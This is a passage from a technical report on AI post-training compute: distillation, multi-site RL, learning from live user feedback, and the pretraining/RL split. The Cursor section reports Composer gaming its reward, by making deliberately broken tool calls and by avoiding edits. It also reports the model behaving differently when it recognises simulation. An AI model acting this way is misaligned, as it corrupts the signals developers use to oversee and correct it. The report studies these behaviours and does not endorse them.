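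The lab compared this with supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's text, which it estimated would need two million prompts to reach 70%. Training the student this way would take 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, nine times as many as distillation used in total. If the developer also had to generate the text, the teacher would need another 3.4 × 10²¹, bringing the total to about 30 times what distillation used. The "9–30×" saving depends on extrapolating the fine-tuning curve, because nobody ran the two-million-prompt version. On the other hand, the lab overstated distillation's compute by counting a 32-billion-parameter teacher when it actually used an 8-billion-parameter one.

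A second experiment compares distillation with RL more directly. The lab trained a model with RL for 70 steps, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than ten steps. The lab estimates that distillation was 50 to 100 times more efficient overall, because it also worked with shorter rollouts and smaller batches.

Compute savings of this size could make distant sites unnecessary. On 64 GPUs, Qwen3's RL would take almost 12 days and its distillation about 28 hours. If an operator needed 100,000 accelerators to finish an RL stage on time, a method that used a tenth of the compute would need 10,000, which might fit in a building the operator already has. The operator could still split the work between sites but would have little reason to. However, Thinking Machines Lab's figures leave out the compute used to train the teacher, and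 Qwen3's 1,800 GPU hours presumably do too.

### How developers use it in 2026

Qwen3's version transfers skills from a large model to small ones, while the largest recent models use distillation to combine skills from several models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that skills from one RL stage tend to degrade in the next, so developers train a separate specialist for each field and then distil them all into one student. The specialists are usually the same size as the student and start from the same base model.

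DeepSeek describes such a pipeline in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The largest V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. DeepSeek had trained an earlier model on all fields together in one mixed RL stage. For V4, it replaced that stage entirely with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialist models, each trained with fine-tuning and then GRPO.

Nvidia keeps the mixed RL stage and adds distillation after it. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia distilled more than ten specialist teachers into the model over two rounds, and some of the second-round teachers started from the first round's student. The student closed 88% of the gap to its teacher on SWE-bench Verified, rising from 65.8% to 71.7% against the teacher's 72.5%. It closed only 17% of the gap on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions. According to Nvidia, the teacher had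 learned from extra data and its better answers used reasoning that the student rarely wrote, so the teacher had little to reinforce.

Hugging Face reports in the same article that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash also learned from several specialist models. For GLM-5, Z.ai used earlier versions of the model as teachers to restore skills that later RL stages had damaged. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used *self-distillation*, in which the model with a hint about the desired behaviour in its context taught the same model without the hint.

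### Generation, learning and scoring

Distillation changes the learner's share of the compute in several ways. The learner can train on every rollout, including failures, and no rollout needs a group for comparison. Using every rollout means an acceptance rate of 1, which by itself doubles the learner's share in the slow-generator case, from 15% to 30%. But the teacher also needs chips for scoring, which is all prefill.

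The table below assumes 5% utilisation for decoding and 35% for everything else. In the last row, the student writes a single action of 1,000 tokens after reading 50,000 tokens of earlier work.

| Setup | Generation | Learning | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rollouts, teacher as large as the student | 64% | 27% | 9% |
| Full rollouts, teacher four times as large | 50% | 21% | 29% |
| Single actions, teacher as large as the student | 22% | 59% | 20% |

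With full rollouts, generation remains the largest job, which is consistent with evidence from real systems. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that generation was usually the slower stage in both RL and distillation, mainly because of a few very long rollouts. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles*, which describes a distillation feature in an open-source training system, also says student rollouts use the most resources.

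Training on single actions is a greater threat to the case for distant sites. Nvidia did this for most of its agent tasks, because complete tasks varied so much in duration that mixing them with ordinary reasoning problems wasted a lot of compute. The student starts from a recorded point in a task and writes only its next turn. The generator reads the history efficiently and decodes very little, but the learner still has to run forward and backward passes over all 51,000 tokens. Training on several actions from the same history together would reduce the learner's work.

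Distillation can also shorten rollouts, because a teacher can score the first few thousand tokens of an unfinished attempt, while a reward for the final result requires a finished one. If shorter rollouts doubled the generator's utilisation to 10%, the learner's share in the first row would rise from 27% to 40%. A concise teacher also shortens rollouts. In LMSYS's experiment, a 35-billion-parameter student wrote about 18,600 tokens per rollout at the start and mostly 5,500 to 6,700 after the first update. Its score on mathematics problems rose from 84.6% to 89.5%, although it received no reward for correct answers.

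On-policy distillation also uses fewer rollouts per update. Nvidia's RL stage used batches of 8,192 rollouts, with 16 per prompt. Its distillation stage used 1,024 prompts with one rollout each, and more rollouts per prompt brought no benefit. Smaller batches can shorten each step but don't change the learner's share.

Distance between sites slows training more when steps are short. Suppose a rollout of 4,000 tokens takes 80 seconds to generate, the learner needs another 80 seconds, and sending data both ways takes two minutes. The full loop then takes 280 seconds for each batch. Nvidia allowed rollouts to be one update old, so the loop can span two steps, and each step would take 140 seconds instead of 80. Cutting the transfers to 17 seconds would reduce this to about 89 seconds. If rollouts could be three updates old, even the two-minute transfer would cause no waiting.

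Old rollouts may do less harm in distillation than in RL. The teacher's weights are fixed, so its probabilities for a given text never go out of date, and the learner can recalculate the student's probabilities with the current weights. With scores for the whole vocabulary, the learner can calculate the exact current divergence at each position of an old rollout. The remaining problem is that an older version of the student generated the text, and production systems still take precautions. For Nvidia's smaller Nemotron 3.5 Super, whose rollouts were one update old, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes dropping any token whose probability had changed more than fivefold in either direction.

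### Sending the teacher's scores

If the teacher and the learner are at different sites, the scores have to be sent between them. One score per sampled token takes almost no space. Scores for a full vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, at two bytes per score, take 300 KB per rollout token, or 9.6 GB for a rollout of 32,000 tokens. The next table extends this to a batch of 1,024 such rollouts.

| Sent for each token | One rollout | Batch of 1,024 | Batch at 10 Gb/s |
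|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the sampled token | 64 KB | 66 MB | 0.05 seconds |
| Scores of 16 likely tokens | 1 MB | 1 GB | 0.8 seconds |
| Teacher's last hidden state (7,168 numbers) | 459 MB | 470 GB | 6 minutes |
| Scores of all 150,000 tokens | 9.6 GB | 9.8 TB | 2.2 hours |

The third row is based on DeepSeek's solution. A language model's last layer turns a list of numbers, the hidden state, into scores for the whole vocabulary. In the largest version of *DeepSeek-V4*, that list has 7,168 entries. DeepSeek stores the hidden states and recalculates the scores during training, which reduces the data by a factor of about 20. The learner then needs a copy of each teacher's last layer, which is about 1.8 GB for a vocabulary of 128,000. DeepSeek designed this to save memory and storage, but it would also reduce network traffic. At 100 Gb/s, the batch of hidden states would take 38 seconds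 to send, and the full scores would take 13 minutes.

Inefficient software can inflate even the small messages. LMSYS originally collected all the candidate tokens from a rollout into one list and had the teacher score the whole list at every position. If a rollout had 5,000 different candidates, the teacher would return 5,000 scores per position when the learner needed 16. The current version requests scores only for each position's own candidates.

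Putting the teacher at the same site as the learner also avoids the traffic. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describes a system that compares full vocabularies by keeping five teachers in CPU memory and loading them onto the training GPUs one at a time. The central site then has to do the scoring as well as the learning, though generation can still happen elsewhere. In the table of compute shares, this raises the central site's share from 27% to 36% with a teacher the same size as the student, and from 21% to 50% with a teacher four times as large.

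It is still unclear whether full-vocabulary scores are worth this. DeepSeek chose them because single-token scores made its gradients noisy and often destabilised training. But in Nvidia's preliminary tests for Nemotron 3 Ultra, matching the full vocabulary or the most likely tokens brought no improvement and consistently did worse on some agent tasks.

Smaller experiments also disagree. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on mathematics and got about the same accuracy from sampled tokens as from the 4, 16 or 64 most likely ones. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) reports better results from several likely tokens than from the sampled one for a text-recognition model with 0.8 billion parameters. An operator with slow links could probably keep most of the benefit by using 16 scores per token,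 and the batch would still take less than a second to send.

### Whether weight updates stay small

The traffic from the learner to the generator depends on how many weights still differ after rounding. Shen, Li and colleagues (*On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, 2026) compared models before and after training. They started RL and distillation from the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint and used the same kind of mathematics problems for both.

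| Training | Weights visibly unchanged over the whole run |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.1% |
| On-policy distillation | 51.6% |
| RL with GRPO | 77.2% |

Distillation changed about twice as many weights as RL (48% against 23%). The share it changed was similar across seven combinations of student, teacher and subject, ranging from 42.9% to 51.4%. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference from RL to distillation's larger updates.

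These figures cover whole runs, so they can't be compared with the 99% of weights that stay unchanged between consecutive RL steps. If distillation also changed twice as many weights per step, a 20 GiB difference would grow to about 40 GiB and take 35 seconds to send at 10 Gb/s instead of 17. That would still be manageable, and a run with a tenth as many steps would send less data in total. But if distillation made the same overall change in far fewer steps, each message could be much more than twice as large. Measuring how many weights change between consecutive distillation steps would settle this.

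### Training the teachers first

Distillation needs a teacher that is better than the student, and developers usually make one with RL. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, tested whether that RL is necessary. They wanted to train the best possible 1.7-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of mathematics problems with checkable answers. They could train the small model directly with GRPO, or train a larger teacher with GRPO and then distil it into the small one. In distillation, the student learned first from the teacher's solutions, then from the teacher's scores of the student's own solutions.

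| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the student | 75.9% | 19.8% |
| Distillation from an 8B teacher without the added RL | 71.5% | 15.0% |
| Distillation from an 8B teacher after RL | 79.3% | 25.2% |
| Distillation from a 14B teacher without the added RL | 72.8% | 16.7% |
| Distillation from a 14B teacher after RL | 78.6% | 24.6% |

Using a larger teacher did not make up for a lack of RL. Teachers that had not been trained with RL both produced worse students than direct GRPO did. Sang and colleagues found the same ranking in the Llama family, where an 8-billion-parameter student scored 55.4% when distilled from a 70-billion-parameter teacher before the teacher's RL, 59.8% with direct GRPO, and 62.1% when distilled from the teacher after its RL. Li and colleagues also got much larger gains from teachers with extra RL than from larger models that had gone through the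 same training as the student.

The comparison equalizes the number of labelled problems but not the compute. Each token of RL takes almost five times as many operations on an 8-billion-parameter teacher as on the 1.7-billion-parameter student. Training on the sparse reward, with the generation it requires, now happens on the teacher instead of the student.

This may be an advantage for an operator with several sites, because specialists train independently and don't need to exchange anything until they are finished. If one mixed RL run needed a learner of 20,000 tightly connected accelerators, ten specialists dividing the same work equally could each use a learner of 2,000 at a different site. Each specialist could also get its rollouts from other sites. Sending a finished teacher of about a terabyte to the distillation site takes 15 minutes at 10 Gb/s and has to happen only once per round.

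The final distillation still needs one learner large enough for the complete model, but the job is shorter. How much this reduces the size of the largest cluster depends on how the developer divides its compute between teachers and student, and neither DeepSeek nor Nvidia specifies that split in its description of distillation. A frontier developer also can't avoid the RL by distilling from another developer's better model, because no other developer has one.

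### Failures on long traces

A teacher's scores are less useful when the student has written something the teacher would never have produced, which is more likely in long rollouts. Li and colleagues measured this by cutting off the student's long solutions at different points and letting the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only two points higher after 16,000.

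They also trained the same student with six limits on rollout length, for 200 steps each. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best. With 10,000 or 15,000 tokens, the two models' predictions grew closer at first and then abruptly diverged. In the 15,000-token run, the ends of the student's answers became erratic, and the problem spread towards the beginning as training continued.

This limit may depend on the models. Nvidia allowed up to 192,000 tokens per rollout for Nemotron 3 Ultra and reported large gains. It had first trained the student briefly on data from its teachers so that they would reason in similar ways. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, the student scored 44.4% with this preparation and 33.0% without it. But Nvidia used single actions for most agent tasks, so the result is weak evidence about distilling a complete two-hour task. Developers may have to keep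 using RL for such tasks, and RL would still need long rollouts.

Self-distillation has another weakness when the teacher sees the answer. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) tested giving the teacher copy information that the student lacked, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. Across five models trained to reason at length, accuracy on three competitions fell by up to 17% in relative terms, which would take a model from 60% to about 50%. The loss was greatest with long rollouts and grew with the amount of information withheld from the student.

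A teacher that is given the solution does not need to reconsider its first idea, so it assigns low probability to words that begin a second check. The student therefore learns to stop checking its work. Kaur and colleagues found fewer signs of verification and backtracking in the trained models, even after allowing for shorter answers. A larger teacher improved the students only when it worked without the solution. Cursor's hints describe a desired behaviour, which probably reveals much less than a full solution.

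## Learning from live deployment

The training methods described so far use rollouts generated only for training. A company with a popular product can instead train on the answers it already generates for customers. The machines that serve users then also act as the generator.

In each cycle, the company serves the current model, logs what users do, and turns their behaviour into rewards. The learner updates the weights, and the company tests the new version and releases it if the results are good.

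### From user behaviour to reward

The simplest reward comes from a user accepting or rejecting a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes this for Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

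0.75·p − 0.25·(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model had mainly learned to leave out unwanted ones.

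An agent's work rarely gets such clear feedback. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model to score each action by what follows it. A passing test suggests success, and a user who asks the same thing again is probably dissatisfied. The judge scores each action +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority score becomes the reward. If the user writes "you should have checked the file first", the judge turns this into a hint for self-distillation. Judging and training run separately from the machines that serve users, so users never wait for training. In tests with simulated users, the model adapted to individual preferences in about ten sessions.

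### Cursor's real-time RL

The best-documented case for a large coding agent is Cursor's. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) described a cycle of about five hours. Each cycle used billions of tokens from sessions with the current version of Composer, and Cursor released the new version only if its evaluation suites showed that nothing had become significantly worse. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026, and Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the product became Grok Build that November.

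Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by comparing versions on live users. Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, without error margins, and they don't separate the effect of live data from that of additional training.

The main attraction of learning from live deployment is realism. Jackson and colleagues say a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says in the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model sometimes recognises a simulated environment and behaves differently there.

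Composer also learned to exploit the live reward. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail and so avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The rate of editing fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

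Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to go unnoticed when users are trying to finish real work. That holds only to the extent that the reward measures what users want, and Cursor noticed the missing edits through its own monitoring. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) found a similar problem. Training on users' positive reactions increased those reactions in live tests but gave the model ways to game the reward.

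### The compute that serving already pays for

Live data removes most of the extra generation from the training budget. Suppose a company serves users with 100,000 accelerators at 5% utilisation, and trains once on a tenth of the tokens this fleet generates, at 35% learner utilisation. By the earlier formula, the learner needs about 4.3% as many accelerators as the serving fleet (3 × 0.1 × 0.05 / 0.35). To train on the same number of tokens from separate rollouts, with an acceptance rate of 0.4, the company would need another 25,000 accelerators for generation.

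| | Separate rollouts | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators serving users | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Added for generation | 25,000 | 0 |
| Added for learning | about 4,300 | about 4,300 |
| Learner's share of added accelerators | 15% | 100% |
| Learner's share of accelerators in the training loop | 15% | 4% |

The central cluster is the same size in both cases, but the live system draws its data from serving sites that may be all over the world. Counting only the hardware added for training leaves out those sites and makes RL look completely concentrated. The table omits the small amount of compute used for scoring, and its figures are based on the assumption that a live token is as useful for training as a simulated one.

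The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommendation system that made this saving. Before the system's full release, its developers had only enough compute to generate separate on-policy rollouts for 1% of users. Afterwards, they could train it on users' reactions to the recommendations it was already making. In one set of live tests, training on this feedback increased time spent in the app by 0.299%, compared with 0.269% when training with a reward model.

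Cursor's learner may also be fairly small. If a cycle used five billion tokens and the model had 32 billion active parameters, like Composer 2, learning would take:

6 × 32 billion × 5 billion ≈ 9.6 × 10²⁰ operations

At 35% utilisation, that is about 770 H100-hours. A cluster of 770 H100s could finish in an hour, then wait four hours for the next batch. Cassano says the training GPUs stand idle for long periods because Cursor keeps the data on-policy. The serving machines keep working during these gaps, so the operator only has to find other work for the training GPUs.

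Live training, however, doesn't replace simulated RL. Users won't provide feedback on a model that's too poor to use, so Cursor first teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation. This stage still needs a generator, which can share hardware with the product. When usage was low, Cursor borrowed GPUs that served Composer 1.5 for Composer 2's multi-region run.

### One answer per prompt

A simulated task can be repeated 16 or 128 times, but a user normally gets one answer. GRPO then has no group of answers to compare, and a good reward may only mean that the task was easy. Suppose half of all tasks succeed 90% of the time and the other half 10%. Comparing each result with the overall average of 50% leaves a variance of 0.25, while comparing it with the average for its own task leaves 0.09. A learner that has only the overall average therefore needs about 2.8 times as many rollouts for an equally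 precise signal.

A critic that predicts each task's difficulty could recover much of the loss, but it would make the learner larger. Without one, the operator can train on bigger batches. Jackson and colleagues say their objective is noisy and needs large batches even when the data is on-policy.

The same user can't judge a second answer from the same starting point, because the first answer has already changed the situation. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a model to predict users' reactions, freezes it, and uses it to simulate their reactions to several recommendations from the same starting point. A reward model trained on user feedback also allows several answers per prompt. Both methods bring back the extra generation and scoring, which can run at any site, along with the errors of simulating people, which live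 data was supposed to avoid.

### Delays that a faster network can't remove

Live RL is slow mainly because people take time to respond and new versions need testing. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for longer, so users may return only every few hours. Feedback would then be less frequent but clearer, because users would judge a finished result. Cassano expects Cursor to lengthen its update interval as tasks grow longer.

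Cursor sends the new weights with the same system it used for Composer 2. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, also speaking to Sequoia Capital, said this usually takes under a minute and at worst a few minutes. The table below uses three minutes.

| Process | Duration | Share taken by a three-minute transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Tab, release and data collection | 1.5–2 hours | 2.5–3.3% |
| Composer, full cycle | about 5 hours | 1% |
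| Roblox search model, tests around first release | 11 days | 0.02% |

If Cursor moved all its serving machines next to the learner and the transfer took no time, the cycle would fall from five hours to four hours and 57 minutes. Cursor could then release about 33.9 versions a week instead of 33.6.

Careful testing can take more than a week, as it did at Roblox. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) reports that Roblox first ran a 2-billion-parameter model for a week in a *shadow deployment*, processing live traffic without affecting users. Roblox then tested one of the model's functions for four days, sending 10% of traffic to the new system and 10% to the old one. This was a new model, so later updates might need less testing.

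Simulated RL avoids this delay because intermediate versions go only to the generator, where a bad one wastes compute but doesn't harm customers. In live RL, every version that collects data is a product release. If testing added a day to Cursor's five-hour cycle, the company could release only 5.8 versions a week. The learner could keep training during the tests, but its data would become stale. With an update every ten minutes, the learner would get about 30 updates ahead of the deployed version during a five-hour cycle and 174 during a 29-hour one. The three-minute transfer accounts for only 0.3 updates in either case.

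*Position* (2026) argues that deployed agents should update with less human control, because relying on people to decide when and how to update them permanently sacrifices performance. But Composer's broken tool calls are a good reason for people to keep checking updates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that production systems usually limit RL to a narrow part of a larger decision process. A general-purpose agent is harder to limit this way, so it probably needs broader tests.

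A staged release can recover some speed. The company could give a new version to a small group of users after basic safety checks, then collect fresh data from them while it completes the slower tests. Users in that group would still risk encountering a fault that the basic checks missed.

### Consent and the location of data

A company may not have the right to train on the conversations it logs. Users may refuse, and contracts with business customers often forbid training on their code. If half the traffic is unavailable, collecting a batch of the same size takes twice as long. The remaining data may also be unrepresentative, for example if large companies refuse more often than individuals.

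Some laws and contracts restrict where data can go. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, allows personal data to leave the European Economic Area only under certain conditions. A serving site in Europe might therefore be able to receive new weights from an American learner but not send it users' conversations.

The company could put a second learner in Europe to train on the local data, and the two would combine their gradients before each update. At two bytes per parameter, the gradient for a model with 1.04 trillion parameters is about 2.1 TB, which takes 28 minutes to send at 10 Gb/s or under three minutes at 100 Gb/s. That would be far too slow for ordinary training, which updates every few seconds, but it could fit into a five-hour cycle with a single large update. Each region would still need a tightly coupled cluster to calculate its own gradient. The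 company would also have to confirm that the gradients don't disclose personal data, because they can sometimes reveal parts of the text used to compute them.

### One update for everyone or one per customer

Cursor currently uses feedback from many users to update a shared model, and every site receives the same weight difference. The learner's size depends on how many tokens it trains on per cycle and how quickly it has to finish, not on the number of serving sites. More traffic doesn't require a larger learner either, because the company can train on a sample.

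Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. Separate training jobs for each customer don't have to communicate, so they can run at different sites. But fully retraining a large model requires a substantial cluster, even if the customer has little data. Standard training with Adam takes about 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimiser data. For a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, that is 16.6 TB, or the memory of about 208 H100s. Each customer would also need a separate copy of the model for serving.

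*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) avoids this by freezing the original model and training a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. The same model takes about 1 TB with the frozen weights in an 8-bit format, so training might fit on two or three servers with eight H100s each. Learning takes about 4N operations per token instead of 6N, because the learner doesn't calculate gradients for the frozen weights. Hu and colleagues note that nearly all of an adapter's weights change at every step, so their system sends the whole adapter. An adapter with one billion parameters would be 2 GB in a 16-bit format and take 1.6 seconds to send at 10 Gb/s. Several customers can share one serving copy of the original model, and each customer's adapter can train in the region where that customer's data has to stay.

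It is difficult to get enough feedback from one customer. If Cursor needed two hours of all its traffic for a batch, a customer with 0.1% of the traffic would take 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks, to produce one. An adapter may learn from less data because it has fewer weights to set, but users' reactions are just as noisy.

Testing each version is slow too. If half of all edits normally persist and the company wants to detect a relative improvement of 2.28%, it needs about 31,000 edits for each of the two versions, by a standard rule of thumb. A customer with 200 developers, each receiving 50 edits a day, would take about six days to provide enough for both.

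## A return to larger pretraining runs

The trends discussed so far would change RL itself, whereas larger pretraining runs would leave it as easy to spread across sites as it is now. But RL would have less effect on how large a developer's largest site needs to be. A developer that has built a huge cluster for pretraining can run the RL learner there afterwards, and perhaps much of the generation too.

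### The larger job sets the size of the site

Pretraining and RL usually run one after the other, so they can use the same chips. If P is the power of the pretraining run, R the power of the whole RL fleet and s the learner share, then:

largest site = the greater of P and s × R

This assumes that pretraining and the learner each need a single site. The table applies the rule to an RL fleet of 1,000 MW.

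| Pretraining run | Learner share | RL learner | Largest site | RL power needed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MW | 20% | 200 MW | 500 MW | 500 MW |
| 500 MW | 60% | 600 MW | 600 MW | 400 MW |
| 1,000 MW | 20% | 200 MW | 1,000 MW | none |
| 1,000 MW | 60% | 600 MW | 1,000 MW | none |

With a 500 MW pretraining run, tripling the learner share enlarges the site by only 100 MW, and the share has no effect until it passes 50%. If the pretraining run doubles, the whole RL fleet fits at the pretraining site. In the third row, the operator could still move 80% of the RL work elsewhere but would not need to.

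A developer may also pretrain its next model while RL continues on the current one. The two jobs don't exchange data, so they can use separate sites, and the largest site doesn't have to grow. The pretraining site then has no spare chips for generation, so the developer needs all 1,000 MW of RL capacity elsewhere.

Duration matters as much as the amount of compute, because finishing the same work in half the time takes twice the power. If pretraining and RL last equally long, the learner needs a larger site than pretraining only when RL uses more than 1/s times as much machine time as pretraining, where s is the learner's share of RL machine time. That threshold is five times at a learner share of 20% and 1.7 times at 60%. If RL lasts only a third as long as pretraining, the thresholds fall to a third of those values.

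The rule leads to a different conclusion for a developer that starts from someone else's model. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 and did only some further pretraining, so its RL learner may well have been its largest tightly coupled job.

### Published figures on the split

Until about September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the stage that includes RL, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). RL compute then grew quickly. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described spending on RL as generally small compared with pretraining. A month later, xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart suggesting that RL and pretraining compute had become about equal.

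The clearest 2026 figure for a named model is for Composer 1.5. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor said it used more compute on RL than had gone into pretraining the base model. We found no such split for 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, though their technical reports may contain partial figures. Estimates for these companies are therefore inferred by outsiders.

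To size a site, an operator has to convert a split measured in operations into machine time. In the slow-generator case from the discussion of the learner's share, utilisation is 5% for generation and 35% for learning. If RL and pretraining performed the same number of operations, and pretraining ran at 35% utilisation, RL would take about 3.7 times as much machine time. But the learner performs only 55% of the RL operations, so it would need 55% as much machine time as pretraining. RL can therefore overtake pretraining in total compute while pretraining still determines the size of the largest site.

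A badly tuned learner could reverse this. Chen and colleagues' first run had 10.5% utilisation, and at that level the learner would need 1.8 times as much machine time as pretraining.

Epoch AI found that final training runs are also a small part of research computing at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax. Much of the rest goes to experiments, many of which could probably run at whichever site has free chips.

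### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, unlike every earlier GPT model. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning techniques let developers do roughly a tenth as much pretraining without losing performance. In Epoch's illustrative example, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training performs about as well as one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of newer post-training.

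OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the training data and the compute for experiments, and was under pressure because Anthropic's models were better at coding. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* adds that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that it has since fixed its problems with pretraining.

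Epoch expected the next main model, GPT-6, to use more compute than GPT-4.5 because it thought post-training could not keep growing without adding substantially to total training compute. By one estimate it cited, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would go from 1% of pretraining compute to parity in eight months, and each further increase would then raise the total considerably. Epoch noted that the extra compute could go to either pretraining or RL, so the forecast supports larger training runs in general but is only weak evidence for a return to pretraining.

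Some evidence suggests that more pretraining still improves performance. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters and used it to predict the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which had ten times as much pretraining. GPT-4.5 performed at least as well as predicted. According to tmychow, developers moved away from larger models because other methods improved performance for less money.

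### Ord's estimate of the returns to RL

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford is the main source of the argument that those lower-compute gains are running out. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), he estimates that RL needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute, which is what a finished model uses to answer.

He began with two graphs that OpenAI published for its first reasoning model, o1. Both show accuracy on AIME, the mathematics competition, as compute increases about a hundredfold. More inference raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. On the graphs' logarithmic compute axis, the RL line is about half as steep as the inference line. Raising accuracy from 20% to 80% therefore takes about 10,000 times as much RL compute, compared with about 100 times as much inference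 compute.

The 10,000 figure is rounded. At 33 percentage points per hundredfold increase, a 60-point gain would take about 4,300 times more RL compute. Ord also used a later graph in which o1 and then o3 rose from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases, and that slope gives about 7,400 times. As a further check, he compared the finished models and found that o3, with about ten times as much RL as o1, reached the same accuracy with a third of the tokens.

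Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Two earlier studies suggest that using 1,000 times more inference compute improves performance about as much as using 100 times more pretraining compute, which is roughly the step between GPT generations. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so matching that step would take a million times more RL compute.

One reason for such poor returns is that the model learns very little from a long rollout. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an earlier essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives the example of a task that takes over a million output tokens. A pass-or-fail reward for that task provides less than one bit of information per million tokens. Learned critics, step-level rewards and distillation all provide more information, so this part of the argument applies mainly to RL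 with outcome rewards.

Poor returns mattered little while RL used far less compute than pretraining. If RL rises tenfold from 1% of pretraining compute, total compute rises only from 1.01 to 1.1 times pretraining. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expects perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from 10 or 100 times more RL, after which further gains will require large increases in total compute.

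But he thinks growth in pretraining has stalled too, so he doesn't predict a return to it. He expects developers to rely instead on longer reasoning after deployment. That would require more serving capacity, which can be spread across many sites.

### Epoch's reply and the best split

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that RL gains come largely through longer outputs, but doubts the 10,000 figure. OpenAI's original graph has few points and no numbers on its compute axis. The slope also depends on the training method. In one study of RL scaling, an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, although at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. If OpenAI's slope doubled too, RL would need only 100 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute.

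Epoch's other objection is that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the cost. This decline mainly addresses Ord's concern about lasting inference bills. Cheaper decoding would also make rollouts cheaper, so a developer could afford more RL, and the learner's share would rise.

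A simple model shows what the disagreement means for pretraining. Suppose each tenfold increase in a stage's compute adds a fixed gain, and the gains from pretraining and RL add up. On Ord's figures, a tenfold increase is worth half a GPT generation in pretraining and a sixth of one in RL. With a fixed budget, the best split is the ratio of those gains:

pretraining : RL = 1/2 : 1/6 = 3 : 1

Doubling RL's slope changes the best ratio of pretraining to RL spending from 3:1 to 3:2. In its article on GPT-5, Epoch estimated that tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pretraining, which would give a ratio of 1:1 or a larger share for RL. A developer that already spends equally on both should move money back to pretraining if the 3:1 estimate is right, but not if Epoch's is.

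Even at a 1:1 ratio, pretraining would need the larger cluster if both stages lasted equally long, whether the learner share was 20% or 60%. This calculation is crude, though. RL may work better on a stronger base model, a larger model needs more compute for every rollout, and a shortage of good text could limit pretraining regardless of its returns.

### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

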